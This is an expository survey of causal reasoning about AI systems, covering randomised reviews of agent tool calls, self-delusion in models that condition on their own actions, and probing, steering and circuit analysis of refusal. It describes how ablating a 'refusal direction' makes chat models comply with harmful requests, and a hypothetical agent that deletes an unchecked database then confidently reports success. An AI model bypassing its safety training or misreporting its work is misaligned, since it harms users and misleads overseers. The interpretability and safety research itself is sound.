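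Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, randomised a safety measure. Each time a customer-service agent in a test environment proposed a tool call, such as cancelling an order, the call was randomly assigned either to go through a review or to run at once. They argue that ordinary logs can be used to find promising places to intervene, but that the effect of intervening cannot be identified from those logs alone. Reviews raised the success rate for several kinds of order handling. In a second environment, the effect varied by agent and by the capability tested, and some reviews appeared to do harm. The design also separates the effect of a single review from the effect of a policy of reviewing every call of some type. The policy effect is not generally the sum of the single effects, because a review changes what the agent does next, and so which later calls there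 are to review.

Experiments can also show that a filter works as designed but doesn't change what people do. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. The manipulation was far stronger in the second trial (95% against 12%). In both trials, making offensive content less visible did not significantly change how often people visited, what they read or what they posted, including how much offensive content they wrote. A company that had only records of visibility could easily have assumed that it did. The front-door formula likewise requires a separate estimate of the mediator's effect on the outcome.

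Some deployment logs already contain data from a randomized experiment. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) describes earlier work on search engines and recommender systems that added controlled randomness to what users saw, or served a random slice of traffic, so that researchers could later use the logs to work out how other policies would have performed. If a filter runs on a random fraction of sessions and the company logs the probability that it runs on each one, analysts don't have to guess what caused it to run.

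### Where the calculus is needed

The do-calculus is most useful for questions about people and past events. A company cannot make its users hostile to see what happens or rerun last year's incidents, and it sometimes cannot justify withholding a protection from a control group. Its records are then the main evidence, but they omit many of the common causes.

Researchers seldom need do-calculus inside a neural network. They can record every activation, and if an analyst records every variable in a graph, all effects between them are identifiable in principle. But this result assumes positive probabilities, and a network that computes its activations from the input without randomness violates that assumption. In the three-neuron network that returns the larger of two numbers, adjusting for the input is impossible, because N₁ has only one value for any given input. Researchers therefore can't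 learn what setting N₁ to zero does from ordinary runs, however many they record, but they can set it to zero and read off the output.

Outside researchers who can use a company's model only through its public interface can choose inputs at random, which identifies the effect of the input on the output without the do-calculus. They can't identify the effects of the activations unless the company gives them access.

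## A language model that takes its own actions as evidence

The difference between observing and intervening also matters while an AI agent works, because its past actions become part of the input for its next decision. When an experienced engineer restarts a server, that is evidence that the server needed restarting. A model that has learned from records of engineers may draw the same conclusion after restarting a server on a guess, even though its guess is no evidence of that. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun pointed out this error in 2010. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls it self-delusion and shows how it arises in large sequence models, including language models.

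### The prize-or-frog game

One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of many of these games. The records show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew.

Let Θ be the location of the prize, A the box opened and O its contents. The graph has the arrows Θ → A, Θ → O and A → O, so Θ is a confounder, like risk in the example of the reviewed runs. The model predicts the expert's games as well as possible. It gives each box a probability of one half, and once the expert has opened box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty.

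Now the model plays alone, without knowing where the prize is. It samples its move from its prediction of what an expert would do, which amounts to tossing a coin. Suppose it picks box 1. If it conditions on this choice before seeing the contents, Bayes' rule gives

P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

and the model is certain of a prize. If the coin had landed the other way, it would have been just as certain about box 2. Treating the choice as an intervention deletes the arrow from Θ to A, which gives

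P(Θ = 1 | do(A = 1)) = P(Θ = 1) = ½

P(prize | do(A = 1)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, A = 1) P(θ) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

This is the right answer. The model can still learn from what it finds in the box. If a frog jumps out, the second calculation correctly places the prize in box 2. The first is undefined in that case, because it gave the frog a probability of zero.

The right calculation depends on the causal graph. If a stagehand put the prize in whichever box the player chose, the arrow would run from A to Θ, and it would be correct to be certain that the chosen box held the prize.

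Real experts make mistakes, which makes the error less obvious. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines ("arms") with unknown odds. The best of five arms pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. From these figures one can work out how a single pull changes the probability that the chosen arm is the best:

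| | Conditioning on the pull | Treating it as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | 20% | 20% |
| After the pull, before the result | 60% | 20% |
| After a reward | 82% | 43% |
| After no reward | 33% | 8% |

A model that conditions on its own pulls becomes more confident that an arm is the best one after pulling it and getting no reward. The pull multiplies the arm's odds against any other arm by six, because experts favour the best arm, and the missing reward divides them by only three. In the simulation, two of the three runs with conditioning settled on a wrong arm. One of them pulled the same wrong arm in 19 of 20 rounds and collected five rewards. All three runs that treated pulls as interventions tried several arms and ended up mostly pulling the best one.

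### Why next-token prediction conditions by default

Training teaches a language model to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. People wrote most of the training text, often using knowledge they didn't write down, so the model learns to infer that knowledge from their words. When the model generates text, it adds each token it samples to its input and processes it like any other token. Nothing in the training objective teaches the model to distinguish a token it observed, x, from one it produced itself, do(x).

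Suppose that θ stands for what the writer knows and that the model produced the second of three words. Ortega and colleagues compare two ways of updating on them:

P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(θ) P(x₁ | θ) P(x₂ | θ, x₁) P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(θ) P(x₁ | θ) P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

The second version drops the factor for the model's own word. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that lacks information about who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The context now contains a statement that Maxwell is the author. People who write such statements have usually seen the title page, so the model continues as if its guess were a fact.

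The hidden variable can also be the skill of whoever is acting. In a card game from Douglas and colleagues, a player chooses diamonds or hearts in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a first card of hearts wins half of the time, and everything else loses. If players choose at random, a quarter of those who start with diamonds win, and half of those who start with hearts do. A model that learns from their games and then imitates the winners starts with hearts two thirds of the time. Confounding makes the model too cautious here, because its first choice reflects how the random players would have continued after a diamond, whereas the model itself would have played the remaining rounds perfectly.

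### Factual and counterfactual teaching

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method with two signals. One signal, factual teaching, applies to observations. The model predicts what will happen next, and the penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to what did happen.

Counterfactual teaching applies to actions. The model predicts the expert's move and then samples its own move from that prediction. An expert who knows the hidden variable then reveals what they would have done in the same position. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the expert's move, so it doesn't depend on which move the model sampled. The game then continues from the model's move.

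The method works because the model chose the past actions in these training games without access to Θ, so those actions carry no information about Θ that it could learn to use. The review lottery gave the right answer for the same reason. After enough training, the model's ordinary predictions match the distribution of the next move or observation given do(past actions) and the past observations.

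Recordings of experts cannot replace a live expert here. Once the model's move differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer applies, and another recording that starts with the model's move may come from a game with a different hidden variable. More recordings would not help. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

### When the error disappears

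Self-delusion occurs only when a variable hidden from the model guided the demonstrator. If the model can see everything the demonstrator acted on, it can condition on Θ, which blocks the back-door path, so observing A and setting A lead to the same prediction. The error is small when the context nearly determines the hidden variable, for instance when a long prompt makes the user's intentions clear.

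Training the model further on the results of its own actions also removes the error. A model trained on expert records learns to predict outcomes with Σ_θ P(o | θ, a) P(θ | a). When the model itself acts, its action is independent of the hidden variable θ, so the data follow the interventional distribution, Σ_θ P(o | θ, a) P(θ). Douglas and colleagues prove that a model retrained on such data learns this distribution. Retraining requires neither an expert nor access to the hidden variable, but the environment has to supply real outcomes. Without them, retraining can make the error worse. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's text ends up in a web corpus and the model is trained on it, this only confirms the model's delusions.

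Douglas and colleagues define delusion formally as

λ(p) = D_KL(p(a | s) ‖ p(a))

where s is the hidden state and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are the same. In the prize-or-frog game, the expert gives the right box a probability of 1 and the model gives it ½, so λ = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The formula measures how strongly the hidden state guided the expert. This indicates how much room there is for delusion, but not how wrong the model's beliefs are.

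Their experiment gives more direct evidence about the model's beliefs. A player has to open a padlock by setting 15 switches to a secret code, flipping one switch per turn. Only the last five positions of the code vary between games. The experts in the training data know the whole code and never need a second try, so a model that imitates them learns that flipping the last switches opens the lock. In a smaller version with three unknown switches, the model flips each of them once, which tries four of the eight combinations, and then predicts success with nearly 100% probability.

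Further training on the model's own games made its predictions of success more accurate but barely changed how often it succeeded. The divergence between its predicted probability of success and the true one fell from 1.39 after training on the experts to 0.18 after the further training, while the share of padlocks it opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. A model trained only on random play opened 0.05%. The retrained model was a transformer with only three layers, and Douglas and colleagues named full-scale language models as the next step.

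### Has reinforcement learning removed the problem?

Since then, developers have begun training language-model agents extensively with reinforcement learning, in which the model acts and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. This exposes the model to the results of its own actions, so it could in principle be the remedy. But it rewards success rather than penalising wrong predictions. The padlock experiment improved a model's predictions without improving its play, and training that rewards only opened padlocks might improve its play without improving its predictions.

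Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that reinforcement learning reduces related errors but does not reliably remove them. None of these tests isolates self-delusion, and newer models have replaced most of those tested.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Google's Gemma 2 models a bandit with ten arms and a history in which one arm appeared up to 100 times. The smallest model chose the most frequent arm 96% of the time, regardless of its rewards, while the largest did so 14% of the time. Reinforcement learning on bandit games cut the rate from 70% to 35% for histories with up to ten repetitions, but it stayed high for longer histories.

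A second test is whether a model infers its own skill from its earlier answers. To a model that predicts text, a page of wrong sums suggests that the writer is bad at sums. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running total over many turns and replaced some of their earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models handled long histories better, but the errors still affected them. Qwen3 models that reason before answering, which they learned to do through reinforcement learning, were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong.

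Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons for this. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to get the task right rather than to continue the text. Or the models may have ignored their earlier answers, since their past reasoning was no longer in the context and their new reasoning never referred to those answers. Deleting old turns also helped models that do not reason, so the second explanation may be enough. Errors in the context still affected some later models. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that earlier mistakes can mislead models even on problems where they were initially confident. On spatial reasoning problems, the correlation between a model's accuracy with two earlier errors in the context and its accuracy without them was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13 for GPT-4.1.

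Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested confidence most directly in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked Gemma 3 which of two latitudes was right for a city, then asked again, either showing its first answer or replacing it with "xx". Neither version contained new information about the city. With the answer hidden, the model's confidence in its first choice was almost exactly what an ideal reasoner's would have been. With the answer visible, its confidence was 21 percentage points too high, and it never changed its answer. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, also stuck to their answers more when they could see them.

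Self-delusion would produce these numbers, but they may have a different cause. When the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model, the effect disappeared, even though another model's answer, unlike Gemma's own, is real evidence about the city. A model that conditions on all text alike should have been swayed by the answer regardless of its source. Kumaran and colleagues instead attribute the effect to a drive for self-consistency.

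Results for agents on longer tasks are mixed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models attempt 100 programming tasks and asked separate instances of the same model to estimate the chance of success at various stages.

| | Before the work | 25% done | 75% done | Finished | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 67% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
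| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 87% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 58% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

Confidence was too high before any work had begun, so the work cannot be the main cause of the overconfidence. Confidence also fell during the work, by about the same amount for tasks that succeeded as for tasks that failed. Finished work sometimes created false confidence, though. For one change to a web browser, the estimate beforehand was 45% and came with a correct description of the main risk. It rose to 82% when the reviewing instance saw the patch, which looked plausible but failed.

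### Confidence that comes from having acted

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete a test database, and the agent finds two databases with unclear labels and deletes one without checking which is which. Engineers who delete a database have usually checked that it is the right one, so a model that conditions on its own action may continue as if it had checked too, and tell the user that the test database is gone. The report's confidence may come entirely from the deletion, so the user can't treat it as evidence that the agent deleted the right database. A human or automated reviewer who takes decisive action as a sign of knowledge would make the same mistake.

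As in the prize-or-frog calculation, an agent's confidence about the facts should not change between its choice and its first new observation, so any rise is an error. Developers can measure the rise by asking the agent for an estimate before it acts and again straight after, or by hiding the action from its context, as Kumaran and colleagues did with models' answers.

Agents can also commit to a prediction in advance. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a procedure in which the agent predicts what a proposed change would accomplish and lists ways the prediction could fail. It gathers new observations to test them only afterward, so it cannot fit the prediction to the evidence.

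Another approach is to train the confidence itself. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), the target for an agent's stated confidence at each step is the probability that the run will succeed, given everything so far. This is an ordinary conditional probability, with the agent's own actions included in the evidence. It is still the right target if the training runs are the agent's own, because the agent chose those actions without any hidden knowledge. If the runs come from people or a better-informed model, the actions reflect knowledge the agent lacks, and the agent can again learn to be confident because it has acted.

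## Refusal in language models: what decoding and steering each show

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests. Much of the research on how models do this concerns the claim that a particular direction in a model's activations is its refusal mechanism. A direction is a vector with one number for each activation in a layer. Some of the evidence comes from reading activations and some from changing them.

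### What a probe shows

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. To build one for refusal, a researcher runs the model on many prompts, records the activation vector h at one layer, and labels each prompt by whether the model refused. Training then finds weights w and an offset b such that σ(w·h + b) predicts the labels, where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researcher measures the probe's accuracy on prompts not used in training.

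A probe estimates P(refusal | h) from a layer's activations h, without intervening on them. In a worked example about refusal, Joshi and colleagues conclude from a successful probe only that refusal is decodable from the layer, not that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. Another concept in an earlier layer might be a confounder, affecting both the activations and refusal.

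A hypothetical model has a layer with only two activations, h₁ and h₂. h₁ is 1 if the request is harmful and 0 otherwise, and h₂ is 1 if the request mentions weapons and 0 otherwise. The model refuses whenever h₁ is above 0.4, and h₂ has no effect on anything. In the researcher's prompts, every harmful request mentions weapons and no harmless one does, so the activations are always (1, 1) or (0, 0). A probe that reads only h₂ therefore predicts refusal perfectly on these prompts, although setting h₂ by hand would change nothing.

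Real probes have the same weakness. Joshi and colleagues describe a probe that could read parts of speech from the activations of BERT, an older language model, with over 97% accuracy. Other researchers then found that similar probes could also learn arbitrary labels, and that erasing the information the probes relied on barely affected how well BERT modelled language.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, studied small models that reason in activations instead of words. One of them, Coconut, feeds its activations back in as input for several steps before it answers. On puzzles about finding a route through a graph, earlier researchers had decoded candidate routes from these steps, with growing weight on the correct one, and concluded that the model was searching. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a control model without the feedback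 loop. Deleting the steps from Coconut hardly changed its accuracy on the puzzles (98.0% with them, 97.8% without). On arithmetic, deleting them reduced accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%, so the model did depend on the steps there, a difference that the decoded routes did not reveal.

### Building a refusal direction and testing it

The best-known evidence for a refusal direction is from 2024. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model they subtracted one average activation from another:

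r = (average of h over harmful prompts) − (average of h over harmless prompts)

If r̂ is r scaled to length 1 and α is a chosen strength, the two standard interventions are

- adding the direction, or steering: h becomes h + αr̂
- removing the direction: h becomes h − (r̂·h)r̂

Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them comply with harmful ones. Arditi and colleagues described the direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal, but cautioned that it might represent something else, such as harm or danger. Later work often omits this caution. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for example, cites the 2024 result as showing that a single direction mediates the refusal mechanism. It builds its own vector from refused and answered prompts instead of harmful and harmless ones.

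The vector comes from observation. It is the difference between two conditional averages, so it reflects everything that differs between the two sets of prompts. Adding the vector to the activations is an intervention, and the resulting refusal rate estimates P(refusal | do(h := h + αr̂)) for the prompts tested. The intervention is soft because the activations still depend on the prompt.

In the invented model, r is (1, 1). Adding r to a harmless request gives (1, 1), and the model refuses. Removing r from a harmful request turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), and the model complies. Both tests succeed even though the second component of r has no effect on refusal. Adding (1, 0) or (1, −3) to the harmless request would also have made the model refuse.

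Now suppose a user makes a harmful request that does not mention weapons, which gives (1, 0). Removing the direction leaves (0.5, −0.5), and the model still refuses because 0.5 is above 0.4. The researcher could not have learned this from the original prompts, no matter how many there were, because harm and weapons always appeared together in them.

Joshi and colleagues explain which conclusions each kind of result supports. Their third case concerns a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safety training.

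| Question | A positive result supports | It does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Do certain activations go with refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The model represents or computes refusal here |
| Does changing the activations change refusal? | It does under the conditions tested | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
| Would a change have made the model refuse this jailbreak? | It would have in this run | The same change works on other prompts |

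### Several directions with the same effect

If the 2024 direction were the refusal mechanism, other directions should not work equally well. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals to help with crimes, do things the model cannot do and answer incomplete questions. Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

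Adding any of the directions had much the same effect. The test set was built so that each model started out refusing half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. In Google's Gemma 2, each of the 11 directions raised both refusal rates above 90%, so the model was no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the wording of the refusals they produced. For example, one made the model stress that it is not human, while others produced moral judgments or terse expressions of confusion.

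Removing a single direction did much less. Joad and colleagues tried each of the 11 in three models, on a mixed pool of harmful prompts that the models normally refused. In 26 of the 33 cases, fewer than 20% of the refusals disappeared. A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds eliminated 70% to 87%. Most of the single directions were therefore sufficient to produce refusal but not necessary for it. (Joad and colleagues also report that removing the main safety direction nearly eliminates refusals of safety-related prompts, which is hard to reconcile with their figures for the mixed pool.)

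*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the 2024 result. In two small models, a single direction could induce and suppress the refusals that come from safety training. Different extraction methods produced different directions that worked about equally well. But removing these directions had little effect when the prompt instructed the model to refuse every request, and even five directions computed from such general refusals did not control them reliably. Each setting had only 50 prompts, but if the result holds up, at least two different mechanisms produce refusals that look alike in the model's output.

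*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives a general explanation of why different vectors can have the same effect. For small changes, adding αv to the activations shifts the model's output scores by about αJv, where J is the matrix of each score's sensitivity to each activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some other vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect, and we cannot distinguish them by measuring the outputs. In the invented model, (0, 1) is such a v₀.

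The proof is weaker than it looks, because J differs from prompt to prompt. A v₀ that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another, so a wider range of prompts could separate vectors that seemed equivalent. The experiments covered two models and five traits, including formality and politeness but not refusal. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector made a negligible difference on average. For one trait, two vectors that pointed in largely opposite directions scored about the same. Venkatesh and Kurapath treat this as striking evidence of equivalence, but it could also mean that neither vector had much effect.

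### Prompts on which steering fails

Researchers usually report the effect of steering as an average over prompts, which can hide large differences between prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) summarises 2024 tests by Tan and colleagues, in which steering had the opposite of the intended effect on a significant share of inputs. The effects were also weaker when the researchers added prompt instructions supporting or opposing the behaviour.

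*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at standard strengths. Much greater strengths almost always changed the measured output, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) examines why steering fails. In the most common type of failure, which accounted for 30% to 90% of failures depending on the test, the prompt's activations pointed away from the steering vector. The paper attributes this to the model not encoding the concept for that prompt. This explanation is based on reading activations, so it needs support from an intervention, just as the original claim did.

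These three papers concern steering in general, but *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) tested refusal specifically. It removed the same direction on the same prompts in ordinary conversation and in tool use. In every model where both settings showed a measurable breakdown, refusal broke down at a lower dose during tool use. A developer who relied on the conversation results would have overestimated how robust refusal was in agents.

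### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are a more ambitious attempt to find meaningful parts in a model's activations. An encoder network turns each activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, called features, of which all but a few are zero. A decoder then reconstructs the activations from the list. Training minimises

(reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the feature values)

where λ sets how strongly training favours lists with few active features.

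A low reconstruction error shows that the list preserves the information in the activations, but not that the model computes with those features. Without the second term, any reversible mixture of the features would do equally well. The second term narrows the choice, but sometimes favours the wrong features. In the invented model, an autoencoder could have one feature for harm and one for weapons, and the values for a harmful request would add up to 2. A single feature along (1, 1) would reconstruct the same activations with a value of only √2 ≈ 1.41, so training would favour it. "Harmful requests that mention weapons" would accurately describe this feature, although weapons play no part in the model's decision.

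Autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different features. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, cite a 2025 experiment in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one.

A good description of a feature is also weaker evidence than it seems. Researchers typically have a language model describe the texts that activate a feature, then score the description by how well it predicts activity on new texts. This tests which texts activate the feature, but not how the feature affects the output. Joshi and colleagues note that such scores can be high even for random structure. Descriptions can also depend on the choice of examples. Joad and colleagues found that some features looked like harm detectors in one dataset and like markers of requests beyond the model's abilities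 in another.

Changing the features gives better evidence. For each kind of refusal, Joad and colleagues picked the ten features that best distinguished refused harmful prompts from harmless prompts that the model answered. Adding these features increased refusal, while randomly chosen features had much weaker effects. The chosen features therefore affect refusal as a group, but they don't always affect harmful prompts more than harmless ones. In Llama, the features picked for requests about crime raised refusal of harmful prompts only from 50% to 59%, but refusal of harmless prompts from 50% to 98%.

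Some autoencoders provably recover the right concepts under certain conditions. Joshi and colleagues describe one that learns from pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. It can recover concepts that vary separately across the pairs, but if sentiment and topic always change together, it cannot separate them. So for the invented model, the researcher has to collect harmful requests that do not mention weapons.

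### Two audits of causal language

Joshi and colleagues also examined how often papers on model internals claim more than their evidence supports. They had Claude Opus 4.5 extract 186 claims from 50 papers, with some human oversight. Claude rated each claim twice on Pearl's three levels, once for what the method could establish and once for what the wording implied. In 53.5% of the 185 claims with a valid score, the wording was at a higher level than the method. Most of these were one level too high, for example when researchers changed some activations and reported having found "the circuit". The rest, 12% of all claims, were two levels too high, typically because researchers used a probe and concluded that a model "encodes" something.

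The percentage depends heavily on how one reads a few common words. Joshi and colleagues treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, although researchers often use it to mean only that a probe can decode something, and their own checklist for authors puts "X encodes Y" at the lowest level. They also ignored hedges such as "may". Excusing the 12 claims whose rating rested only on conventional phrasing lowers the figure to 47%. When Claude Opus 4.5 rated the claims again with a fixed prompt, the figure was 41.9%. Seven language models all agreed on the level of the wording for only 34% of the claims. Joshi and colleagues present the result as a measure of how easily readers could be misled, not as evidence that the findings are wrong.

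Economists who make a causal claim usually state the assumptions that make the effect identifiable, and Lin and Liu checked whether interpretability papers do the same. A single coder examined ten papers, chosen to cover four areas of research. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five offered a performance measure as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true for the claim to hold, and three more did so in part.

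Two people coded a sample of 30 papers using only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. They also found no dedicated section, but this adds little to the first result because nobody would expect one in an abstract. The coders often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed any assumptions (kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Either 19 or 26 papers substituted a performance measure for assumptions, depending on the rule for settling disagreements.

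The missing sections in the first ten papers are thus the firmest finding of the two audits. Lin and Liu's remedy, which does not depend on the exact percentages, is for papers to list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would follow if it failed. For the refusal direction, one assumption would be that the harmful and harmless prompts do not differ in any other way that matters. Harmful prompts without the usual vocabulary could test this.

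### The pragmatic reply

Some researchers see little need for any of this. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the 2024 refusal paper, and others argued in 2025 that interpretability researchers should choose test tasks tied to a practical goal and judge methods by their results on those tasks. On this view, if adding a vector makes a model refuse when it should, it does not matter whether other vectors would do the same.

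Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations under which the method would pass the test but fail in use. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoders, which did well in tests but failed when the data changed.

For some purposes, the pragmatic view is right. A randomised test measures the effect of an intervention under the conditions of the test, even if nobody understands the mechanism. The review lottery in the first example worked this way. Joshi and colleagues accept that steering may need only the right group of directions, while editing a single fact requires the exact direction. Formal guarantees are also limited, because they depend on assumptions about the data that someone has to check in deployment.

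The pragmatic view is weakest when a model will be used under different conditions from those it was tested in. Jailbreaks are an obvious case, since attackers look for prompts that developers did not try. A developer who tests the invented model on thousands of prompts of the types (1, 1) and (0, 0) will see a perfect score and learn nothing about (1, 0). Even a developer who cares only about results would benefit from writing down the assumption that harm and weapons go together, because it would at least show which prompt to try next.

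### Counterfactuals in a network that can be rerun

Joshi and colleagues doubt that anyone can verify counterfactual claims, and they base this on Pearl's three steps for answering a counterfactual question. The steps are to infer the outside factors from what happened, change the variable, and work out the result with the outside factors held fixed. In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the question is what it would have written if one layer's activations had been those it has for "The Colosseum is in". They argue that ordinary activation patching carries out only the second step and lacks the structural model needed for the other two.

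This is too pessimistic for a network that runs without randomness. The prompt is on record and the program is the structural model, so one more run completes all three steps. Arditi and colleagues had their models always choose the most likely next token, so rerunning a prompt with the refusal direction removed shows what the model would have written without it. Under Joshi and colleagues' own coding rules for the audit, patching on a single prompt counts as counterfactual evidence.

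The same method shows whether a direction was necessary for a particular refusal, meaning that the model would have complied without it. It does not rule out the involvement of other directions, and other parts of a network can sometimes compensate for a missing direction.

Many models choose their tokens at random, which makes the random numbers a second outside factor. Wang and colleagues sampled three responses to each prompt, so a difference between two individual responses could be due to chance. Reusing saved random numbers removes this problem. The answer is then exact, unlike the answer for a single reviewed run, because the sampling program determines how each random number becomes a token.

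Counterfactual questions about concepts are harder. For example, would the invented model have refused the request (1, 0) if it had not recognised the request as harmful? The model complies if we set h₁ to 0, but still refuses if we remove the direction r. Both results are certain, but only the first answers the question, and we know this only because we defined h₁ as harm. Real models don't come with such definitions, and Joad and colleagues' 11 directions would all be candidates for "refusal".

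Rerunning the network also leaves out everything outside it, including the user. If an agent had refused the first step of a task, the user might have rephrased the request or gone elsewhere. The developer can recompute the refusal exactly, but not what the user would have done next.

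## A circuit in GPT-2: what replacing activations can establish

In steering, researchers change one direction in a model's activations and record what the model writes. Research on circuits is more ambitious, because researchers try to work out which components carry out a task and what those components pass to one another. The standard example is GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object and the only name that appears once.

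In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) measured performance by the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next word, and the logit difference here is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. A head moves information from earlier words to later ones and adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which all later layers read. Wang and colleagues attributed most of the task to a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. The three main groups work in sequence:

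- Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has appeared before and pass on the position of its first appearance.
- S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for the subject, "John") make later heads pay less attention to "John".
- Name Mover Heads copy the name they still attend to, "Mary", to the output.

Two more groups help detect the repetition, and a pair of Negative Name Mover Heads lowers the score of the correct name. The last group, the Backup Name Mover Heads, takes over when the Name Movers are missing.

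### Patching as an intervention

Most of the evidence for the circuit comes from variants of activation patching. The basic experiment on one head has four steps.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the logit difference.
2. Run it on a donor prompt, here the same sentence with three unrelated names, and save the head's output.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but replace the head's output with the saved one.
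4. Let all later layers recompute, and record the new logit difference.

Step 3 is the hard intervention do(H = h), where H is the head's output and h is the saved value. The donor prompt contains no repeated name, so if the logit difference falls sharply, the head was probably carrying information the model needed to tell the names apart.

Researchers could also set the head's output to zero, but later layers may rely on its usual average. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way, so they removed heads altogether by replacing each head's output with its average over donor prompts.

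Step 4 determines which effect the experiment measures. Let A be the output of one head and B the output of a later head that reads it, each summarised by a single number. Suppose that B copies A, that the logit difference is A + B, and that both heads are at 2 in the clean run, which makes the logit difference 4. If a researcher sets A to 0 and lets B recompute, B also becomes 0 and the logit difference falls by 4. This is the total effect. If the researcher sets A to 0 but holds B at 2, the logit difference falls by only 2, which is the controlled direct effect. (On a single prompt, the natural direct effect is the same.)

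Wang and colleagues used both ideas in path patching, which sends the replaced output along chosen paths and keeps it from the others. They first looked for heads whose effect on the output doesn't pass through any other head, and found the Name Movers. They then looked for heads that affect what the Name Movers attend to, and worked backwards to the start of the circuit.

Well-chosen donor sentences can also show what information a head passes on. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the repetition-detecting heads with their outputs from sentences where the repeated name was in a different position. The logit difference fell at least 88% as far as it did when they patched the S-Inhibition Heads themselves. When the donor sentences had a different name in the same position, the fall was less than 8% as large. So these heads mainly transmit the position of the repeated name, and very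 little about which name it is.

### Sufficient, necessary and complete

Joshi and colleagues argue that a successful patch shows only that changing the patched components is enough to shift the output on average. Other components might have the same effect, and the model might produce the same behaviour without the patched ones. They object to the common practice of reporting such a patch as the discovery of "the mechanism" for a behaviour.

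Wang and colleagues describe a model with two identical circuits that answers correctly if either works. Restoring one circuit in a broken run repairs the answer, so each is sufficient. Removing one from a working run doesn't change the answer, so neither is necessary. In a model that needs both circuits, removing one breaks the answer, and restoring only one when both are broken doesn't repair it. Joshi and colleagues therefore recommend patching in both directions.

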